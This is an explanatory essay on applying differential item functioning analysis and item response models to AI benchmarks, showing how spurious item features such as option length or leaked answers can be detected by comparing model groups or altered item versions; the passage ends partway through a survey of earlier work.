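# Using differential item functioning analysis to find spurious features in AI capability benchmarks

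## Differential item functioning and spurious features: the basic ideas

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis is a family of statistical methods for finding test questions that two groups of equally able test takers answer correctly at different rates. Psychometricians, who apply statistics to mental and educational testing, developed it in the United States to look for exam questions that might be unfair to minority or female candidates. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. The test takers are then models, and the two groups might be the models of rival companies. Researchers hope DIF analysis will identify questions that models get right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

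### From a score to a claim about capability

A benchmark score might show that a model answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. Few people care about those particular questions. They read the score as a statement about the model, for instance that it reasons well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, treats that reading as an inference that needs its own evidence. The inference is about a construct, which is an attribute, such as mathematical reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. Testers infer it from responses to items, the individual questions or tasks in the benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which can be measured directly. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the construct it is meant to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that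 this question becomes pressing for abstract abilities like reasoning.

One item shows how this inference can fail. The question is "What is the capital of France?" and the options are Berlin, Madrid, Paris and Rome. *Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened only the "Paris" option, adding a remark about the city's art, fashion and cuisine. Another version lengthened only "Berlin". Neither remark helps a test taker who does not know the answer, and neither should confuse one who does. The paper then made the same two kinds of change across MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and scores changed considerably.

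| Model | Original MMLU score (%) | Right option lengthened | One wrong option lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 29 points or lost 24 depending on which option was longer. The score of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o changed by less than five points either way. Accidental hints probably don't explain these changes, since only one of 100 rewritten items checked by hand had a problem.

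All of these models are old, and they answered without first reasoning step by step. Evidence on newer models is more mixed. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked models that take images as well as text to choose the right description of a photographed bird. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, chose correctly 66% of the time when all four descriptions were short, but only 44% when the three wrong ones were long. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.5% in both conditions. Claude did better when only the right description was long (80%) than when all four were long (65%), but when only the right description was long, it also named more features to check against the photograph than the wrong ones did, so length may not explain the whole difference.

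A habit of picking the longest option can raise a model's score on a whole benchmark without any change in its capability. A model that can work out 60 of 100 four-option items and guesses blindly at the other 40 gets about 10 of those right, for a score of about 70. If the right option is the longest in half of the items, and the model picks the longest option whenever it is stuck, it gets about 20 of the 40 right and scores about 80.

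Option length is in this case a spurious feature: a property of an item that changes the chance of a correct answer but is no part of the construct. Wording, layout and the position of the right answer can be spurious features too. The systematic score differences that they cause belong to construct-irrelevant variance, the name for all systematic differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter writes the response of model $i$ to item $j$ as

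$$Y_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \gamma_j N_i + z_{ij}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's standing on the construct, $N_i$ its standing on some nuisance (say, how strongly it leans towards long options) and $z_{ij}$ whatever is peculiar to that item. The weights $\lambda_j$ and $\gamma_j$ express how much the item draws on each. Quirks of single items tend to average out over a long benchmark. A nuisance that runs through many items does not, and so a benchmark can produce the same ranking on every run and still measure the wrong thing.

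Exam writers have known about the length cue for decades. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 item-writing rules from education, including the rule that options should be similar in length. Its automated check flagged 52% of the sampled items in HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, for breaking that rule.

It is harder to say how much such cues distort scores. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model fine-tuned to answer from the options alone reached 34% on SuperGPQA, where chance is 10%. But Balepur and colleagues point out that a capable model can sometimes reconstruct the question from its options, which is closer to reasoning than to cheating. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, their judges put the share of items solvable from the options at 83%, but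 at only 6% after excluding items whose question the models had correctly inferred. So items that look suspicious may or may not be flawed. DIF analysis instead examines the pattern of correct and incorrect answers.

### Equal ability, unequal chances

The analysis compares a reference group, which serves as the baseline, with a focal group. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the statistical methods, start from a condition that a well-behaved item should meet. Let $Y_j$ be 1 for a correct answer to item $j$ and 0 for an incorrect one, let $\theta$ be ability and let $G$ be the group. Then

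$$\Pr(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta,\, G = \text{reference}) = \Pr(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta,\, G = \text{focal}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if, at some level of ability, test takers from different groups have different probabilities of success on it. Without DIF, knowing a test taker's group doesn't help predict their success once their ability is known. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) states this condition for HarmBench, a safety benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests: two models with the same ability to refuse should have the same probability of passing an item, whichever company built them.

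The condition addresses an old problem in American testing. Critics feared that ability tests put African-American and Hispanic candidates at a disadvantage because of their cultural background, and test makers began to review their questions for what they called item bias. Raw success rates could not show whether a question was biased, because the groups might also differ in the skill the test was supposed to measure. In *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, Holland and Thayer (1986) of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, applied a method from medical statistics. Mantel and Haenszel had published it in 1959 for retrospective studies of disease. It sorts people into layers, compares the two groups within each layer and pools the comparisons into one number. In a test, each layer holds the candidates with the same score.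 The abstract of the 1986 report uses both "item bias", in quotation marks, and the more neutral "differential item functioning", which soon replaced it.

The fairness question determined which groups ETS compared. According to *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), the reference group was generally white or male candidates, and the focal groups were women and several ethnic minorities. AI models have no such ready-made groups. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter suggests grouping them by model family, architecture or training method, and this choice strongly affects what an analysis can find.

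### Item response models

To state DIF more exactly one needs a formula for the chance of a correct answer. Item response theory (IRT) supplies several. The simplest is the one-parameter model, usually known as the Rasch model:

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, in logits, where a logit is a unit of the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Under this model, those log-odds are $\theta - b$. A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one more logit of ability raises that chance to 73%.

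The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a$, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability around the point $\theta = b$:

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

An item's discrimination is how sharply it separates test takers just below its difficulty from those just above it.

Multiple-choice items need one more refinement, because even a hopeless test taker will sometimes guess right. The three-parameter model puts a floor $c$ under the curve:

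$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

With four equally tempting options, $c$ would be about 0.25. Options are seldom equally tempting, so analysts estimate $c$ from the data. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on DIF for biology educators, calls it a pseudo-guessing parameter for that reason. The chance of success at $\theta = b$ is now $(1 + c)/2$, or 62.5% when $c$ is 0.25. Setting $c$ to 0 gives the two-parameter model, and setting $a$ to 1 as well gives the Rasch model.

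DIF then means that an item has different parameters in the two groups. Wallin and Huang write the two-parameter log-odds as $a\theta + d$, with $b = -d/a$, and let the focal group have a discrimination of $a + \gamma$ and an intercept of $d + \delta$. The gap between the groups in log-odds at ability $\theta$ is

$$\Delta(\theta) = \delta + \gamma\theta$$

If $\gamma$ is zero and $\delta$ is not, the gap is the same at every level of ability. This is uniform DIF, and it means the item is harder for one group by a fixed number of logits. If $\gamma$ is not zero, the gap changes with ability, and the DIF is non-uniform. The one-parameter model can represent only uniform DIF, because difficulty is its only item parameter.

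An item shows non-uniform DIF if, for example, its difficulty is 0 in both groups but its discrimination is 1 in the reference group and 0.5 in the focal group. At ability 2, the reference group succeeds 88% of the time and the focal group 73%. At ability −2, the focal group has the advantage, succeeding 27% of the time against the reference group's 12%. *Checking Equity* describes non-uniform DIF as the two curves crossing. Wallin and Huang are more careful, since the curves can cross outside the range of ability that matters in practice. One group then has the advantage throughout that range, but the size of the advantage varies.

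The floor can differ as well, and this may be the natural way to describe the length habit. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and its longest option is correct. The floor is 0.25 for models without the habit and 0.60 for models that tend to choose the longest option. At ability −2, the chances of a correct answer are 34% without the habit and 65% with it. At ability 2, they are 91% and 95%, so the feature helps weak models much more than strong ones. Zhao and colleagues obtained scores with roughly this pattern. Qwen2.5 1.5B gained far more from a longer right answer than GPT-4o did, although they fitted no response model and GPT-4o also had less room to improve.

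### Impact is not DIF

Two groups can perform differently on an item because one is better at what the item tests. Psychometricians call a real difference in the construct "impact". Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish impact from DIF before describing the ETS procedures, under the maxim that one must "compare the comparable".

Under the one-parameter model, an AI model of ability 1 has a chance of $1/(1 + e^{-0.5})$, or 62%, of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0.5. An AI model of ability 0 has a 38% chance. This gap of 24 percentage points is not DIF, because models of the same ability have the same chance whichever group they belong to.

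Now suppose an item is 0.8 logits harder for the focal group. If a model from each group has ability equal to the item's difficulty in the reference group, the reference model succeeds 50% of the time and the focal model 31%. This difference in success rates at equal ability is DIF. A difference in ability can also offset DIF. A focal model with 0.8 logits more ability would succeed 50% of the time on this item, so success rates alone would not reveal the DIF.

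*Checking Equity* has a worked example of each kind. On a 20-item test of homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state, 246 men averaged 12.70 correct answers and 405 women averaged 11.92. The difference was statistically significant, but three different methods found no item with DIF, and the tutorial concludes that the gap reflects a real difference in understanding. That conclusion is a little strong, because the tutorial also says that groups of fewer than 500 may be too small for its IRT analysis, so the analysis could have missed moderate DIF. The opposite case is a simulation with 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose total scores have exactly the same distribution, with a mean of 11.60. Two of the 20 items were designed to have DIF, and all three methods found them.

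The same caution applies to leaderboards. On HarmBench, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* reports an average pass rate of 0.776 for 48 closed models (available only through their developer's service) and 0.507 for 33 models that are mostly open-weight (anyone can download their parameters). This large gap is not by itself evidence of DIF, because the closed models may simply be better at refusing.

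Studies of language models have found average shifts larger than 0.8 logits. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared benchmark items in English with their versions in other languages. In MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 48% of items on average showed significant DIF, and the mean shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits. In MMLU, 32% did, and the mean shift was 1.50 logits. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the probability of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty.

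All of this assumes that analysts know which models are equally able. In practice, they estimate both ability and DIF from the same responses. Without further assumptions, they cannot tell from the data whether a group is less able or the items are all harder for it.

### When DIF counts as bias

DIF is a statistical signal, and someone has to judge what an item ought to measure before calling the item biased or the feature behind the signal spurious. Zieky states that no statistic can determine whether a question is biased. For example, women may find a question about breast cancer on a nursing licensing exam easier than equally skilled men do. If every nurse ought to know the answer, the question is fair despite the DIF. The same question might be unfair on a test of general knowledge.

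*Checking Equity* reports that women did better than matched men on an item about childhood illnesses in a Czech medical school's admission test. Content experts attributed this to women in the country spending more time with children, and the faculty kept the item because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. The tutorial also describes mathematics problems that ask for the tip due to a waiter. A student still learning English may know "tip" only as the end of a pointed object, and so fail a percentage problem they could otherwise solve. The wording of these problems is a spurious feature because English vocabulary is not part of calculating percentages.

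An item can show DIF even when it has no flaw and its content clearly belongs to the construct. Zieky imagines a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Candidates with equal total scores are then roughly equal in algebra, but may differ in geometry. If one group is stronger in geometry, the geometry questions will show DIF because candidates with equal total scores are not well matched in geometry. The same would happen on a mathematics benchmark with few geometry questions if one family of models were stronger in geometry than another.

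Some writing on AI evaluation skips this step. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes an item with DIF as one that rewards a construct-irrelevant feature, such as a formatting convention or a quirk in how a model splits text, though one of its exercises covers when DIF might reflect a genuine difference. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* takes group differences after matching as evidence that an item responds to something other than the target construct. This inference holds only if the construct is a single ability and the matching has captured it. Zieky's geometry questions would be judged to measure something other than the target construct by the same reasoning, even though they belong on a mathematics exam.

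Expert judgement cannot replace the statistic either. *Checking Equity* describes a 1993 study of a 78-item science test for fifth graders in Utah, in which content experts flagged one item as possibly biased. The DIF analysis flagged nine items, but not that one.

DIF analysis may also miss a spurious feature entirely. If all models relied on option length to the same degree, models of equal ability would still have equal chances on every item, so no item would be flagged even though the scores were inflated. An item that is flagged, meanwhile, may reflect a legitimate part of the capability. How far can DIF analysis distinguish a surface feature, such as answer format or wording, from the capability that a benchmark claims to measure?

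## Choosing what to compare so that a spurious feature can show

A spurious feature causes DIF only when the groups being compared respond to it differently, so the choice of groups determines which features an analysis could find. Adding one term to the Rasch model makes this precise.

### Which features leave DIF behind

Let $\theta_i$ be the ability of model $i$ and $b_j$ the difficulty of item $j$, as before. The loading $\gamma_j$ is the strength of the feature in item $j$, and $N_i$ is the reliance of model $i$ on that feature. The log-odds of a correct answer are then

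$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j + \gamma_j N_i$$

This is a log-odds version of the response equation from Stanford AIMS Lab. For option length, $\gamma_j$ could be 1 when the right option is the longest, 0 when all options are equally long and −1 when a wrong option is the longest. A model with a reliance of 0.8 gains 0.8 logits if the right option is the longest and loses 0.8 if a wrong one is.

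Now compare focal and reference models of the same ability on the same item. Ability and difficulty cancel, which leaves an average gap of $\gamma_j(\bar N_F - \bar N_R)$, where $\bar N_F$ and $\bar N_R$ are the average reliance of the focal and reference models at that ability. But analysts have to estimate ability from the same responses, so part of the feature's effect can end up in the ability estimates. If those estimates credit the focal group with $c$ logits of ability that it does not have, the analysis finds

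$$\mathrm{DIF}_j = \gamma_j(\bar N_F - \bar N_R) - c$$

with positive values for items that are easier for the focal group.

Suppose a test has ten items, the feature has a loading of 1 wherever it occurs, and the focal models rely on it 0.8 logits more than the reference models do.

| Items with the feature | Items that set the ability scale | False credit $c$ | DIF on items with the feature | DIF on the other items |
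|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | The 7 others | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 of 10 | All 10, averaged | 0.24 | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| 10 of 10 | Any | 0.80 | 0 | (none) |

If three items have the feature and the seven harmless ones set the scale, the full 0.8 logits appear on the three affected items. Where a reference model has a 50% chance of success on one of them, an equally able focal model has a 69% chance. Using the average of all ten items to set the scale instead overestimates the focal group's ability by 0.24 logits, so the harmless items look slightly harder for it than they are. If all ten items have the feature, the focal models answer exactly as models with 0.8 logits more ability would, so no statistic computed from those answers can distinguish the feature from greater ability. If the feature affects most items but not all, the result depends heavily on which items the analyst trusts to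 set the scale.

Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes nuisances that testers can record, such as answer position or prompt length, from those they cannot. Testers can control for a recorded nuisance or randomise it. An unrecorded nuisance that occurs across the items is confounded with ability, and testers cannot separate their effects using a single benchmark.

A feature that all models exploit equally leaves no DIF either. If every model has a reliance of 0.8, the three affected items just appear 0.8 logits easier. So item difficulty absorbs any reliance that all models share, and ability absorbs any loading that all items share. Only the remainder can appear as DIF. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes DIF as an item-by-group interaction, an effect that depends on the combination of item and group.

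Equally able models from the groups being compared must also differ in how much they rely on the feature. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, longer right options helped the weakest model far more than GPT-4o. If reliance on length fell with ability in the same way in every model family, equally able models from different families would rely on it equally, and a comparison of families would show no DIF, even if one family consisted mostly of weak models that relied heavily on length. The feature would still do harm, because items with a long right option would separate strong models from weak ones less sharply in every family.

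Differences within a group can also average out. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two variants of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, differed by only 17 correct answers across 5,761 items. On a task about humorous edits to names, they scored 109 and 113 out of 250, but one did better on items whose correct answer was A and the other on items whose correct answer was C. A gap on one task could be partly chance. But if the two variants do prefer different answer positions, an analysis that grouped all Mistral models together would hide that difference. Grouping models by their final stage of training might reveal it.

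### Groups of models on the same items

The most direct design compares two or more groups of AI models on one set of items. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this with existing records of between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks. They compared five families: Qwen from Alibaba, Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google, Phi from Microsoft and the models of the French company Mistral. In the notation used here, their equation is

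$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \eta_{ij} - b_j + \delta_{j,f(i)}$$

where $\eta_{ij}$ is the contribution of the model's capabilities to its performance on that item, and $\delta_{j,f(i)}$ is the extra advantage or disadvantage of its family $f(i)$. The five family effects on each item add up to zero, so no family has to serve as the reference group.

The groups must have answered the same items under the same conditions, including the prompt, length limit and scoring rule. If one family reasoned step by step and another had to answer immediately, items with long calculations would show DIF because of the test conditions. The groups must also overlap in ability, or there will be no equally able models to compare. Some items must also lack the feature, as the ten-item example shows.

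Even then, model families differ in many ways besides any one feature. Zheng and Yang assigned models to families by searching model names for the family's name, and they warn that such labels can mix architecture, training method, training data and the habits of the people who uploaded the models. An item could favour Qwen because of the item's layout, or because Alibaba trained Qwen on more problems of that kind.

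They let estimated capability, $\eta_{ij}$, vary along as many dimensions as helped to predict the answers of new models, because a single ability would leave many legitimate differences between models unexplained. For MMLU and BBH this came to 128 dimensions. The procedure doesn't use family labels, but it also can't distinguish capabilities from other traits that predict answers. If a preference for long options helped to predict answers across many items, it could become one of the 128 dimensions, and the adjustment would remove it along with genuine ability. With too few dimensions, a real strength in geometry looks like DIF.

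Comparing families works best for features tied to something a whole family shares, such as how its models split text into tokens or the answer format that dominated their training. A narrower comparison is better for a habit that might come from one stage of training. To test whether training on human preferences makes models favour long options, an analyst could compare models that had this training with models from the same base that did not. These groups share an architecture and most of their training data. The extra training might also raise ability, but matching models on ability would account for any improvement that was equal across items.

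Analysts can also group models by when their training data end, which helps to detect leaked answers. If a benchmark appeared online in 2024, models trained on data up to 2023 could not have memorised it, but later models could. The newer models should then have an unusual advantage on the leaked items. Educational researchers have a similar problem when a teaching programme shows pupils material that later appears in the test. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, simulated this for a 16-item test with 500 people in each group. The programme taught nothing, but prior exposure raised the log-odds of success on the affected items by 0.4 to 0.5. The plain average of the item effects made this look like learning. A robust average, which gives little or no weight to items with outlying effects, was much closer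 to zero when fewer than half of the items were affected.

Comparing old and new models may reveal a leak of a few benchmark items, but a leak of the whole benchmark will look like progress. Items could also show DIF without any leak, because newer models have improved in other ways. For instance, they may be better at long chains of reasoning, which would give them an advantage on items that need such reasoning. And if nearly every new model is stronger than every old one, few old and new models can be matched on ability.

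### Humans and models on the same items

Comparing AI models with people can reveal a reliance that all the models share, which no comparison among the models can do. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, makes such a comparison. If every model has a reliance of 0.8 on some feature and people have a reliance of 0.1, an item with a loading of 1 will be 0.7 logits easier for the models than for equally able people. Comparing models with people suits features that matter only to machines, such as memorised answers or words that are split awkwardly into tokens. It is less promising for option length, because people also notice when the right option is long.

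The main difficulty is defining "equally able". In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to giving AI models tests designed for people. First, test makers estimated the properties of the items from a particular human population, and these properties may not carry over to machines. Second, the construct being measured may not carry over either. Their example is personality questionnaires, which usually word some items in reverse, so a model that always picks the same option can score near the middle of the scale. The human average is also near the middle, so the model looks human without having anything like a human personality.

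Capability tests have a milder version of this problem. A chatbot that knows a huge number of facts but understands diagrams poorly could have the same total score as a student with the opposite strengths. Factual items would then favour the chatbot and diagram items the student, even if none of them contained a spurious feature. Zieky's geometry example involved one such difference between groups of people, and there may be dozens between people and language models. Test conditions also differ, since people get tired and run out of time. A flagged item in this design is therefore only weak evidence that wording or format is responsible until the analyst has ruled out many other explanations.

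### The same models on two versions of each item

An analyst can instead keep the models fixed and change the items, for example by shuffling the options or shortening the longest one. The two "groups" are then the answers to the original items and the answers to the altered ones. Halpin and Gilbert developed a useful theory for this in the context of trials of educational programmes. They call a treatment's effect on the construct impact, and its effects on particular items DIF. By definition, impact would also appear on other tests of the same construct.

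To separate them, they fit the two-parameter model to the treated and untreated people separately and set average ability to zero in both groups. Any real gain in ability then appears in the item intercepts, because the treated group finds every item easier. If the log-odds on item $j$ are $a_j\theta + d_j$, with a second subscript of 1 for the treated group and 0 for the untreated one, the treatment effect on that item is

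$$e_j = \frac{d_{j1} - d_{j0}}{a_{j0}}$$

Suppose a programme raises ability by 0.4. The intercept rises by 0.4 on an item with a discrimination of 1 and by 0.8 on an item with a discrimination of 2. Dividing each rise by the item's discrimination gives an $e_j$ of 0.4 for both. Halpin and Gilbert prove that $e_j$ equals the impact, here 0.4, if and only if the item has no DIF. If $e_j$ varies across items by more than sampling error, at least some items have DIF.

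In one re-analysed American mathematics trial, 13 items fell into two fairly uniform clusters with different effects. The programme might have rehearsed the items in one cluster too closely, or the items in the other might have had little to do with what it taught. The robust average follows the most common effect, and judging whether that is the true effect requires examining the content of the test.

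AI models have an advantage over people in this design. A school trial has to compare different pupils, whom random assignment makes alike only on average, but one AI model can answer both versions. Sühr and colleagues count this among the opportunities that machine learning has and psychology lacks: researchers can observe directly what happens when the same model receives different options or a different order. If the alteration removes the feature and changes nothing else, the log-odds of model $i$ on item $j$ fall by

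$$(\theta_i - b_j + \gamma_j N_i) - (\theta_i - b_j) = \gamma_j N_i$$

Ability cancels for each model separately, so the analyst no longer needs to find equally able models in two groups. Reliance shared by all models also becomes visible. If every model has a reliance of 0.8 and three of the ten items have the feature, those three become 0.8 logits harder in the altered version.

If all ten items have the feature, they all become 0.8 logits harder. By Halpin and Gilbert's definitions, an equal effect on every item is impact, as though removing the cue had made the models less able. But the analyst knows that these are the same models with the same parameters. It is therefore reasonable to hold ability fixed across the two versions, and the full 0.8 logits then appear on every item. This knowledge has to come from the design, since the responses alone would fit a loss of ability equally well.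 (The standard errors also need attention. Those of Halpin and Gilbert are for two separate groups, and the same models answering twice call for a paired analysis.)

Holding ability fixed is only justified if both versions require the same capability. Translated versions clearly do not, since a mathematics problem in Swahili tests knowledge of Swahili as well as mathematics. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used the same set of about 100 models in every language, but did not assume that they were equally able in each. It aligned the scales using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. A general drop in Swahili scores then counts as lower ability in that language, and only an item's departure from that drop counts as DIF.

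Smaller alterations can have the same problem. Removing the options from a multiple-choice question removes any length cue, but the model must then produce the answer instead of recognising it. Rewording a question that a model memorised during training takes away the memorised answer as well as the feature the rewording targeted. In each case the change in log-odds is $\gamma_j N_i$ plus another effect of the alteration.

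One remedy is to make a second alteration that leaves the suspected feature unchanged. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) did this for a measure of bias rather than capability, but the design carries over. Ten models rated stereotyped and counter-stereotyped continuations of 362 English items, then did the same for translations into seven languages. For comparison, Kumar also reworded the English items, mostly by machine-translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. Back-translation did not reliably shift the average score in any of the 30 combinations of model and back-translation. Scores on individual items changed considerably, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, the changes had a standard deviation of 0.20 after rewording, almost as large as the 0.21 after translation. Without the reworded items, it would have been easy to attribute changes on single items to the new language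 when any rewording might have caused them.

Kumar also found that in 37 translations the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences had become identical, mostly because the pronoun in the new language did not mark gender. Translation also often turned the word "BLANK", which marked a gap to be filled, into a word for "empty".

Another remedy is to give both versions to two groups of models, calculate each group's average fall in log-odds on an item, and subtract one from the other. Any extra difficulty that the alteration adds equally for both groups cancels, leaving $\gamma_j(\bar N_F - \bar N_R)$. The groups no longer need to be equally able, provided the model for the log-odds is right. In the example where all ten items have the feature, the analyst would find the full 0.8 logits on each item this way, but no difference by comparing the groups on the original items alone. The method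 still fails if the alteration makes the items harder for one group for a legitimate reason, as translation into Chinese might for models with little Chinese in their training data.

Analysts can compare two versions of each item when the feature can be changed without changing the underlying problem, as with option order, length, layout or the names in a word problem. They have to suspect the feature beforehand. Comparing groups on existing items doesn't require this, and can identify items that nobody had thought to question.

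### Whether a benchmark works the same way for different models

Anyone who compares scores between models assumes that the items measure the same thing in each model. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance. For an item scored right or wrong, it is the same as the absence of DIF.

Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody can assume invariance between language models. They point to MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy in law by 10 percentage points and lowers it in chemistry by 30, the model gains about 176 correct answers and loses about 91, so its total rises by about 85. They consider it absurd to conclude that more training in law has increased the model's general intelligence. Because developers fine-tune their models to different degrees and on different data, the same total can reflect different things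 in different models. They object to treating scores as measurements of a trait, but they accept benchmarks as a way to rank models and encourage competition.

The argument is sound, but it is a reason to run a DIF analysis, which tests invariance one item at a time. If an analyst compared models that had extra legal training with models that had not, and matched them on total score, the law questions would tend to favour the models with legal training and the chemistry questions would tend to favour the others. The analyst would then have evidence against invariance and know which items violated it. Legal knowledge is part of the construct if MMLU is meant to measure academic knowledge, but probably isn't if it is meant to measure general intelligence.

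Zheng and Yang's results suggest that invariance fails between model families, at least at the level of individual items. They split the people and organisations who uploaded the models into two halves and estimated the family effects separately in each. The effects agreed moderately, with median correlations between 0.31 and 0.59 depending on the benchmark. Of the fifth of items with the largest family differences in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. The same family had the advantage on 44% to 73% of these shared items. All of these figures were higher than in any of 500 random reshufflings.

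This is good evidence that the effects do not come from a few eccentric uploaders. It is weaker evidence about families in general, because different uploaders often start from the same base model, and both halves may have inherited its quirks. Zheng and Yang also acknowledge that neither of their two methods of adjusting for capability need have removed every real difference. In five of the ten samples they used to choose the number of dimensions, the largest number they tried predicted answers best, so there may have been more structure to find. (They used a smaller number whenever it predicted almost as well.)

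DIF analysis can provide evidence against invariance but has trouble establishing it. An advantage spread evenly over all the items looks like ability, and with few models, the analysis may miss moderate DIF on a single item. When invariance fails, Sühr and colleagues say, the test may be flawed or the construct may differ between the groups. Zheng and Yang examined whether item content could help explain DIF. They took 250 items with large, stable differences between model families and paired each with a similar item without such differences. Two language models labelled the items for ten kinds of content without being told which items had DIF. The largest difference was in spatial and temporal content, which was 9.6 percentage points less common in the items with DIF according to one model's labels. The difference was 0.8 points in the other model's labels, and neither result was statistically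 significant.

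## Item response models on AI benchmarks: the data and their limits

Every comparison described so far needs a record of which models answered which items correctly. Analysts arrange this record as a response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item, and enter 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. An item response model estimates the models' abilities and the items' parameters from this matrix. Psychometricians developed these methods for large numbers of people answering a few dozen questions. AI benchmarks usually have thousands of questions and about a hundred models, and this difference causes most of the difficulty in applying these methods to benchmarks.

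### Collecting the responses

Each entry in the matrix depends on the model, the item, the prompt, the scoring rule and decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifting the Benchmark Iceberg with Item-Response Theory*, showed that minor changes to such details can alter the ranking of models. Even when every model has the same settings, they may suit one group better. For example, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, limited 192 chat models to 1,024 tokens per answer. That is plenty for refusing a harmful request, but on hard mathematics problems it would cut off models that reason at length. If one model family reasoned at length more often than another, the items with the longest solutions would show DIF.

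Scoring also adds noise. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put the same items to the same online services more than once and counted how often the score changed. The median was 2.8% of items on a benchmark scored by a trained classifier and 25% on TruthfulQA, where the score depends on whether an answer is similar enough to a reference text. These random changes hide real DIF, and a scoring rule that favours one model family's style of answer creates DIF. Services also change without notice. After two months, one of them gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation, so analysts should collect all their responses within a short period.

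They should also keep more than right-or-wrong scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive that stores the original item, the text the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score as separate fields. With these records, an analyst can rescore old responses if the scoring rule is suspect, or look up the order of the answer options each model was given if that order may have affected the results.

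The analyst must also decide what counts as a test taker. For a multiple-choice exam, the natural choice is the model. In agentic benchmarks, a model carries out a task over many steps inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages those steps. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that performance on these benchmarks depends on the scaffold as much as on the model. If every company's models run in that company's own scaffold, a comparison of companies mixes the effects of the model and the scaffold. Running all the models in one scaffold solves this. The analyst can instead treat each combination of model and scaffold as a test taker and compare scaffolds, which might reveal tasks that suit one scaffold for incidental reasons.

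A single run could be the test taker too, since models often give different answers to the same question. But five runs of one model are not five models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps one row per model and records the number of successes. With five runs, the count is

$$K_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(5,\, P_{ij})$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the chance that model $i$ solves item $j$ on any one run.

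Repeated runs measure each model's performance more precisely, but they provide little information about how other models would perform. Suppose that equally able models differ on an item by a standard deviation of one logit because each has learned slightly different things. With 12 models and 32 runs each, the standard error of the item's difficulty is about 0.3 logits, even if all the abilities are known. With 100 models and a single run each, it is about 0.2, from roughly a quarter as many responses. An analyst who treated the 384 runs as 384 independent test takers would estimate the standard error at about 0.1, which is far too low.

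### What researchers have fitted so far

Researchers applied item response theory to machine learning well before chatbots became common. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used it in 2016 and 2019 to study classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, treating the classifiers as test takers and each case as an item. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied the theory to game-playing systems, treating each video game as one item.

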